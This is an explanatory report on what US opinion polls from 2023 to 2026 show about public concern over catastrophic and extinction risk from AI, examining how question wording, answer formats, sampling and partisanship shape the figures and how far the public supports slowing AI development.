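# What polls show about public concern over catastrophic AI risk

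## What would it mean for the public to underweight a catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes deaths or loss of human control on a vast scale, up to human extinction. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. By the autumn of 2026, both were regularly in the news in the United States. Leaders of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, were calling for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), while President Trump resisted one because he feared it would give China an advantage.

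In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked adults about the most important issues in their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living. Far more adults therefore say they worry about AI threatening human survival than count AI among their most important voting issues, which may or may not be a mistake on the public's part.

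### The claim that public anger misses the gravest danger

Some people who campaign for AI regulation think the public directs its anger about AI at jobs, scams and deepfakes, and gives too little weight to the gravest danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who openly want to mobilise the public, develop this argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI. But that share held steady through three years of prominent warnings, while some polls showed growing worry about job loss and deepfakes. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that don't touch their own lives.

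Everyday grievances about AI are easy to find. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and 48% of Americans strongly oppose one, according to Gallup figures in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers told Gallup they were worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. This figure can't be fairly compared with Quinnipiac's 73%, because Gallup asked workers about their own jobs and technology in general, while Quinnipiac asked all adults about AI and the whole of humanity. The comparison would seem to reverse the campaigners' claim, but anyone who picks two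 numbers from two polls to prove that claim makes the same mistake.

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on political science to explain why underweighting the risk would matter to someone who wants frontier AI regulated. Politicians respond to public demand mostly on the issues that the public ranks high. Elites and institutions decide the rest, and in the United States these include a strong technology lobby, an administration that favours acceleration, and new Super PACs (groups that raise and spend money on elections) supporting candidates who would leave AI unregulated. Broad public approval of regulation then has little effect. Trippenbach and colleagues propose campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that the pressure produces rules that also cover the worst risks. But if people already give the danger serious weight and see no way to act on it, a better choice of message would not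 address the actual problem.

### Belief, concern, endorsement and salience

Much of the confusion comes from treating all polls on AI as measures of the same thing. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey literature, warns that what people think about AI differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Researchers have mostly asked what people think. Across 189 studies from 2014 to 2023, 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge and judgments, 4% with emotions and 7% with behaviour.

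It helps to distinguish four aspects of public opinion about catastrophic risk. Belief is how likely a respondent says an outcome is. Concern is how worried the respondent says they are about it, whatever its likelihood. Endorsement is agreement with a statement or policy the pollster puts to them. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds and political choices, compared with other issues.

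Take an invented respondent, Carla, a home-care aide whose rent went up in the spring.

| Measure | Sample question | Carla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills most people within 50 years? | Fairly likely, perhaps one in four |
| Concern | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Very concerned |
| Endorsement | Do you support or oppose independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development? | Strongly support |
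| Salience | What is the most important issue in your vote for Congress? | Housing costs, then health care |

Carla's answers are consistent. Her rent is due every month, and she may think that her representative can do something about housing but very little about AI. Or the two candidates in her district may sound alike on AI, so the issue cannot help her choose between them, however much it frightens her. Real voters have some reason to feel that way. In AP-NORC's September poll, which Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A pollster who asked Carla only the concern question would count her among the alarmed, but one who asked only the salience question would not hear her mention AI.

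People can also be very concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may reasonably be very concerned about it, so Quinnipiac's 73% is not an estimate of how many people expect disaster. Questions about belief often have vague answer options. About two-thirds of respondents in a mid-September poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), but "moderate" might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. Endorsement is the easiest response to give. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. That question at least mentions a drawback, but many don't, and any question of this type is open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever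 statement a survey presents.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement for scientists and public figures to sign. Its wording comes up often in this literature. The signatories agreed that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other threats to society as a whole, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

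The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up discussion. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The press release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, so the organisers saw themselves as joining an existing public worry.

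Pollsters later asked the general public whether they agreed with the same sentence or a close variant. The answers measure only endorsement. The sentence gives no probability, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can agree with it. It also doesn't specify any tradeoffs. It places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three, so people can agree with it without putting AI ahead of any other concern, especially everyday ones such as rent.

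### Rating questions, forced choices and open answers

The format of a question matters about as much as its subject. In a rating question, respondents judge each item separately, so many items can score high. AP-NORC used this format in September when it asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half gave them to promoting innovation. Answers like these show that people care about human control, but show almost nothing about what they would give up for it.

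A forced choice makes respondents pick one or a few items over others. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans, 33% chose autonomous agents, and 12% offered no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about human misuse. The figures do not quite support this, because they show how many people chose each option, not how strongly they preferred it. A respondent who finds both prospects terrifying but is slightly more worried about misuse counts the same as one who dismisses the threat from autonomous AI. Misuse can also be catastrophic rather than an everyday harm, for example if somebody uses AI to make a plague.

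AP-NORC's October question about voting issues is closer to a rating question than a ranking. The five shares that EconoTimes reports (economy, cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI) add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five. The 35% for AI is therefore the share of adults who included it in a fairly long list of issues. The share who would put it first must be smaller, probably much smaller. Wording affects these numbers for any issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of adults named the Iran war among their most important issues, while 47% of registered voters told Gallup in the same month that the situation in Iran was extremely important to their vote. Iran was still near the top in Gallup's results, behind the economy and healthcare, as Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

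All of these questions give respondents a list. In an open-ended question, people answer in their own words and the pollster's staff sort the replies into categories afterwards. This is a better test of salience because nobody has just reminded respondents of AI. The Economist/YouGov poll (2026) asks an open-ended question about the most important issue and a separate fixed-answer question about whether AI is advancing too quickly. Open-ended questions can also produce surprising results, such as one that Eileen Yam, director of science and society research at the Pew Research Center, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain why. The most common answer, given by 27% of this group, was erosion of human abilities and relationships, while 17% cited loss of control over AI (about one in ten of all adults)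 and 9% cited job loss (about one in twenty). But people answering an open-ended question may write down only what comes to mind first and leave out other dangers they fear.

Some people have no settled view. If the pollster gives them no way to say so, they may make up an answer on the spot. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Pew often offers "not sure" for this reason. When it asked adults whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, a third chose that option.

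### What a sample can and cannot guarantee

A poll of one or two thousand people can describe some 260 million adults if the pollster chooses them well. The best method is a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. AP-NORC draws on a standing panel that NORC recruits this way. But of 112 AI survey studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, only 18% used probability samples, while 39% recruited people online and adjusted the results for who responded, and 43% recruited online without adjusting.

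Pollsters usually adjust their samples by weighting responses. If young adults make up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, the pollster counts each young respondent twice. This corrects the balance of ages, but the young people who answer surveys may still differ from those who never do. Weighting also makes the estimates less precise.

The margin of error measures that precision. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% level is about 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*. For the 2,140 adults in the September poll, that gives 2.1 points. AP-NORC (2026) reports 2.9 points in its topline, the document with the poll's exact wording and overall results. A simple random sample of about 1,140 people would have the same margin. Most of the difference is presumably due to weighting. For the 405 independents in the same poll, the margin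 is 6.6 points, so a five-point gap between independents and everyone else may be due to sampling error.

If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the figure that the same question would get from the whole population. This margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled. It leaves out the effects of loaded wording, the order of the answers, non-attitudes and people who decline to take part. The topline from ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) cautions that "sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls". Pollsters try to reduce some of these problems; AP-NORC, for example, reverses the order of the answer options for half its sample on some questions. Selective quotation is harder to prevent. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14%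 saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two about equal. Quoting only the first two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one but omit the largest group.

The gap between 73% and 35% is too large to be due to chance in samples of more than a thousand. It must come from the difference between the questions or from the people answering them.

### Three ways to read the gap

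People may doubt the risk. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible might still tell a pollster who brings up human survival that they are "somewhat concerned", since the answer commits them to nothing. If so, many people asked how likely a catastrophe is should give low estimates or say "not sure", and campaigners would need to persuade them that the risk is real.

Alternatively, people may believe in the risk but put other things first, as Carla does. In that case, AI should rank low even among people who think catastrophe is likely, and convincing more people of the danger would do little to raise its ranking.

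The remaining possibility is that the public does not underweight the risk at all. Calling a weight too low requires a standard, and the obvious candidate is expected harm, the size of a harm times its probability. A 1% chance of an event that kills all 340 million or so Americans comes to 3.4 million expected deaths, far more than most of the issues voters rank above AI could cause. But a voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI has no reason to let it decide their vote, whatever the expected harm. And 35% is arguably a lot of people to name AI among their most important issues when the worst of what they fear from it has never happened.

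## How many Americans fear an AI catastrophe, and how much does the wording matter?

Polls since 2023 have found anywhere from 4% to 73% of Americans alarmed that AI could end humanity. Opinion shifted over those three years, but most of the spread comes from differences in the questions.

### The main polls side by side

The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, conducted with the university's schools of computing and business on September 24–27, 2026. In that poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned, 11% not concerned at all, and about 2% gave no answer. The poll came at the end of a month of alarming news about AI.

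Two weeks earlier, a figure of 63% had circulated under headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). It comes from a Politico poll, for which the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on September 13–15. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. These answers show how large people think the risk is, and the word "fear" comes from the headlines. Without the people who answered "moderate", the share falls from 63% to 37%. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the formula for a simple random sample of 2,064 people, so it seems not to account for weighting.

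Almost a year earlier, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". One was "AI will destroy humanity", which 20% thought very likely, 34% somewhat likely (53% together, after rounding) and 47% unlikely.

Other question formats give lower numbers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% included robots or AI. The question with the longest record is YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which 20,810 adults answered in a single day. In the same month as that 2023 poll, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about extinction within ten years and within fifty.

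| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
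| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 20% very, 34% somewhat likely |
| YouGov | August 14–16, 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% included robots or AI |
| YouGov | April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 19% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
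| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Likelihood that AI will cause human extinction within 10 or 50 years | 9% (10 years) and 22% (50 years) at least moderately likely |

### What each wording asks of people

Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that "could potentially" become a threat, and people can agree with that without expecting any harm to occur. Yahoo/YouGov asked respondents to judge whether AI *will* destroy humanity, and the share who thought that likely was 20 points lower. Wording probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since news in the eleven months between the polls may also have changed opinions.

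"Concerned" also has several meanings. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents may be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. Nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad, so people who read the question as asking how bad it would be will say they are concerned, however likely they think extinction is.

The phrase "destroy humanity" has a different problem, because "humanity" can mean either the species or the quality of being human. Yahoo/YouGov asked about this prediction near the end of a long series of questions about AI, shortly after several on friendship, romance and sex with chatbots. Some respondents may well have been thinking of the decay of human relationships, which was part of the most common type of answer when Pew asked people to explain AI's risks in their own words. "Extinct" is less open to that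 reading, which may be one reason only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely in mid-2026, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

Time limits make a large difference. Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. That same month, YouGov asked without a time limit, and 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would end the human race. The 44% can include people who expect this to happen centuries from now, while the 22% cannot. The answer scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which suits people who see a small but real chance. YouGov's scale went from "not very likely" to "somewhat likely", and some of these people will choose "somewhat likely" on such a scale.

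Yahoo/YouGov also gave people no way to say they were unsure about the predictions, so everyone who answered had to pick a side. YouGov's April 2023 question included that option, and 13% chose it. Leaving those people out raises the share who were concerned from 46% to about 53%. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, which suggests that most of those who were undecided also picked a side.

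None of these pollsters asked for a percentage, so the public's answers are hard to compare with experts' numerical estimates. The verbal labels are also hard to compare with each other. In April 2023, 17% of YouGov's respondents thought it very likely that AI would end the human race. Yahoo/YouGov's figure for "very likely" in 2025 was 20%, and 17% told Public First in 2026 that destruction was "almost certain". "Almost certain" is a stronger phrase than "very likely", and more people would presumably have chosen the weaker one if Public First had offered it, so the group of firm believers may have grown over those three years despite the similar figures.

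The lowest figures come from forced choices. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. When YouGov let people choose up to three, 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war. These questions measure only how AI ranks against other dangers.

### YouGov's check on its own question

Earlier questions in YouGov's poll of April 3, 2023 might have frightened people into their answers about the end of the human race. Before that question, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. The question about a pause quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

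After feedback from the press and on social media, YouGov reworked the questionnaire and surveyed 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the question about a pause later. The new version first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes. The 10% who said extinction from AI was impossible skipped the question about concern. The results barely changed. 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% a few days earlier.

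So the earlier questions had probably not frightened people much. YouGov changed what surrounded the question but kept the question itself more or less the same, so the check is weaker evidence about the effect of wording. YouGov did not test "worried" in place of "concerned", or the addition of a time limit.

YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% for the basic question, 61% when it cited the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. Adding arguments seems to have mattered much less here than time limits and answer options do elsewhere.

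The list of nine causes puts the 46% in proportion:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

AI ranked fifth for concern but only seventh for likelihood, ahead of infertility and aliens. Far more people thought extinction from an act of God was likely (62%) than thought extinction from AI was (44%), but slightly fewer were concerned about an act of God. Perhaps many of the people who expect God to end humanity aren't afraid of it.

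In the same check, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned, so at least 23% of the sample were concerned about this specific cause but had not been concerned about the end of the human race in general. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it. Naming a cause therefore creates some of the concern that polls record, and this presumably applies to AI as well. A YouGov survey in early 2026 fits this pattern: 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, although nuclear weapons are a technology too.

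### Worry in daily life in 2023

Rethink Priorities wanted to know whether people who say they are concerned about AI spend time worrying about it. It asked 2,444 people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It found that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Rethink Priorities recruited the respondents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and adjusted the results to match the US population.

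That same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The two results are compatible because many people will express concern about a danger when asked but rarely think about it otherwise. The daily-worry question covered every bad effect of AI, so daily worry about extinction was probably rarer. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and a belief in extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that harms such as job loss are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may feel they can do more about them.

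Rethink Priorities says it had no comparison for judging how low 72% is. Most people may also go through an ordinary day without worrying much about climate change or nuclear war. The survey was also done before the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and before most Americans had used a chatbot. In spring 2026, 47% of adult citizens chose "concerned" and 54% chose "cautious" from a list of feelings about advances in AI (YouGov, 2026), though people can choose a word from a list with much less concern than it takes to worry daily.

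### Liberals and conservatives move apart

YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race several times, which makes it the best record of change. The share of Americans who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, when YouGov asked 1,989 adults. It was down to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, but YouGov found it back at 43% by June 2025.

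YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A typical YouGov sample of about 1,100 people contains perhaps 300 liberals, for whom the margin of error would be six or seven points, so a 19-point rise is too large to be noise. Some of the rise may come from changes in who identifies as liberal.

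Even among liberals, the share was 61%, well below the 73% that Quinnipiac found among all adults that month. Unless opinion shifted sharply within a few weeks, at least 12 points of the 73% must come from differences between the polls, such as the softer wording and the small number of people without an opinion.

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals. If the fear now belongs mainly to one side, the national average could rise even though about half the political spectrum has not moved. Republican politicians would then feel little new pressure from their voters. Democrats might take up the issue with more energy, since parties tend to campaign on what their supporters care about, but a law that needs votes from both parties could become harder to pass. President Trump has also dismissed warnings about existential risk, so some people may now tell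 pollsters that AI threatens the human race partly to show disapproval of him.

Other polls also suggest a partisan split, but a limited one. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The share who thought it "almost certain" was the same in both groups, as Landymore notes. The parties are further apart on AI's dangers in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider them very serious. Climate change divides the parties more than AI does. When YouGov asked in August 2025 for likely causes of human extinction, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans included climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans included AI. The Republican lead on AI may be an artefact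 of the format, because the number of choices was limited and Democrats who chose climate change had fewer left for AI.

### Do the answers reflect real opinions?

A sceptic could put all these results down to acquiescence and non-attitudes, in other words to politeness and guesswork.

The best support for this objection comes from the predictions in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. In that poll, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must have given both answers. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since humans might lose control of machines no smarter than themselves. But in 2023, 67% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. AI improved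 enormously between the two surveys, so it would be odd if the public had really come to believe that it never would. More likely, many people agree with whichever statement they are shown.

Another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. Just before the predictions, Yahoo/YouGov asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, and 47% said mostly negative. Then 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 6% thought destruction was likely but didn't expect a mostly negative effect. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans really expect AI to destroy humanity, and the true share is probably lower. Still, respondents did not agree with all five predictions equally. The destruction of humanity got the fewest "likely" answers and the most flat rejections.

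Acquiescence explains the responses on YouGov's nine causes much less well. People who agree out of habit should say they are concerned about everything, but only 10% were concerned about all nine causes, and 17% about none. Alien invasion provides a rough baseline: even if the 25% who said they were concerned about it were all just being agreeable, concern about AI was still 21 points higher. In the three-pick format, where respondents have nothing to agree with, 2% picked aliens, 3% a zombie apocalypse and 16% AI.

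The differences by age are more informative. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war. If young people were simply more likely to say yes, they would have reported more concern about nuclear weapons too. People who often used AI tools were much more concerned about AI than people who never did (63% against 37%), but no more concerned about nuclear weapons. Concern also rises with self-reported knowledge of AI. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points above the average. Invented answers would probably come mostly from people who had never thought about the subject, rather than from this group.

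Embarrassment might also distort the results in either direction, since respondents may fear looking unhinged for expecting extinction or naive for dismissing it. Rethink Priorities tried to get around this by asking people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. A few respondents might have been hiding their fears, but people may also be bad at guessing what others think, and Rethink Priorities drew no firm conclusion.

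Non-attitudes are harder to rule out than acquiescence. YouGov's two polls of April 2023 agreed almost exactly, but two polls of a thousand people answering at random would also give nearly the same totals. To find out how many people hold a stable view, a pollster would have to ask the same people again months later. However, random answers cannot explain a rise of 19 points among liberals and none among conservatives. Any liberals who took their view from politicians or commentators they trust would still have a real opinion.

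People also seem to have thought about the matter by September 2026. Only 24% told Quinnipiac that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, which would be unlikely if people were agreeing with everything out of politeness. Yet about half of Politico's respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% put the warnings down to marketing.

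Respondents with no firm view will usually choose the mildest answer that sounds responsible, such as "somewhat concerned" or "moderate risk". The stronger answers alone account for 38% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll (very concerned) and 37% in Politico's (a significant risk or near certainty). Counting only these surely understates concern, because many people who say "somewhat" mean it. But even by this count, more than a third of American adults took the danger seriously in September 2026.

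## Do majorities want extinction risk made a priority and AI development slowed?

When asked, most Americans say that extinction risk should be a priority and that AI development should slow down, and far more hold these views than report strong fear. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% of adults said they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival, while 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. So at least about half of those who want companies to slow down or stop are less than very concerned about survival, and they may have other reasons.

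### The 2023 statement as a poll question

Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,407 US adults about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, starting three days after it was published. Respondents rated both their agreement with the statement and their support for it, in random order. After adjusting the sample to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. The totals are similar, so there is little sign that many people thought the statement was true without wanting anything done about it.

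The same survey asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. A majority thus endorsed the statement while half the public put the chance at roughly 15% or less. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may still reject the policies needed to act on it. Someone could also want AI regulated but find the comparison with nuclear war overblown.

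A month later, YouGov put the same wording to 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulating AI, and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports this figure. The eleven-point difference from the Rethink Priorities survey may largely reflect how each pollster treated people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Among Rethink Priorities respondents who took a side, 69% agreed.

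Later polls repeated the wording with narrower groups. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a public talk at Harvard. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. Soares gave the talk, which was based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who choose to attend a talk on that book are a poor guide to what others think.

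The undergraduates are more interesting, because Rethink Priorities also found the most disagreement with the statement among 18- to 24-year-olds. Yet in YouGov's poll of April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. A group can therefore be more worried than others about extinction from AI and still be more likely to disagree with a statement calling it a priority. Young people may object to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, or think the statement should also mention climate change.

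### How many say AI is moving too fast

Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI more often than about the statement, and the results are fairly steady. Ortutay and Sanders report that in late September 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans doing so, according to Labow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too fast" in a February survey, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow.

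Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone picked one. The "too fast" share is nearly the same in both polls, but "about right" and "too slow" together are 14 points higher in AP-NORC's. People with no settled view seem to choose those two answers when they have to pick, which suggests that few of the people who say "too fast" lack a real opinion. The comparison is rough because the surveys were seven months apart, with a good deal of alarming news in between.

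A Fox News poll of registered voters found that six in ten said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten were content with the pace and 6% wanted it faster. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the lowest recent figure, from a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Fewer than one in ten said "too slow" in every poll that gives a figure for that answer.

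Quinnipiac asked a more demanding question in the same week as AP-NORC, giving people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Of those polled, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

The combined 77% is 13 points above AP-NORC's figure for "too fast". News events can't explain the gap, since the interviews took place on almost the same days. One likely cause is that Quinnipiac offered two answers that favoured holding AI back, while AP-NORC offered one. Slowing down also looks like the moderate choice next to a complete stop, which attracts people who are unsure.

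CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll from earlier in the month of publication, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The poll found them optimistic about AI's scientific advances, which may be why most don't want to stop it.

### Pauses and safety rules

Support for a pause looks much stronger when people judge it on its own. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that the public affairs firm ran for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That is about twice the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll a year later, even though the news about AI had become far more alarming by then.

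The difference in format probably explains this. Bryson Gillette had people rate several approaches separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both that and a pause. Quinnipiac made people choose one approach, and most chose to slow down. Many people who support a pause would apparently accept slower development instead.

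Some of the support in the ratings may also come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how well they could identify what current AI systems can do. Among the lowest scorers, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of the same group supported unrestricted development. Different people may have supported the two approaches, but acquiescence would produce the same pattern.

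Large majorities also support AI regulation in general. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities in both parties said "too little", though only 53% of Republicans did. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails", including 74% who called it very important.

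Democrats and Republicans agree more when a question uses vaguer words. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 76% said they prioritised safety in AI and 12% innovation. Democrats (80%) and Republicans (73%) were only seven points apart on safety, while the gap on AP-NORC's question about pace was 22 points. "Safety" can mean protecting children from chatbots, stopping hackers or preventing extinction, so a Republican and a Democrat can both choose it with different dangers in mind.

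### Opposition to superintelligence

People who warn of extinction mostly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bryson Gillette called it "superhuman AI" and, before asking about it, described it to respondents as systems that greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, including improving themselves. Respondents were also told that many researchers expected such systems to follow soon after AI that matches human experts, perhaps within weeks, and that proponents argue for enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

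After reading this, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About another third would allow it only once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe, so 64% held one of these two positions. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Two-thirds nevertheless thought superhuman AI would be developed, while 23% thought governments or the limits of technology would prevent it.

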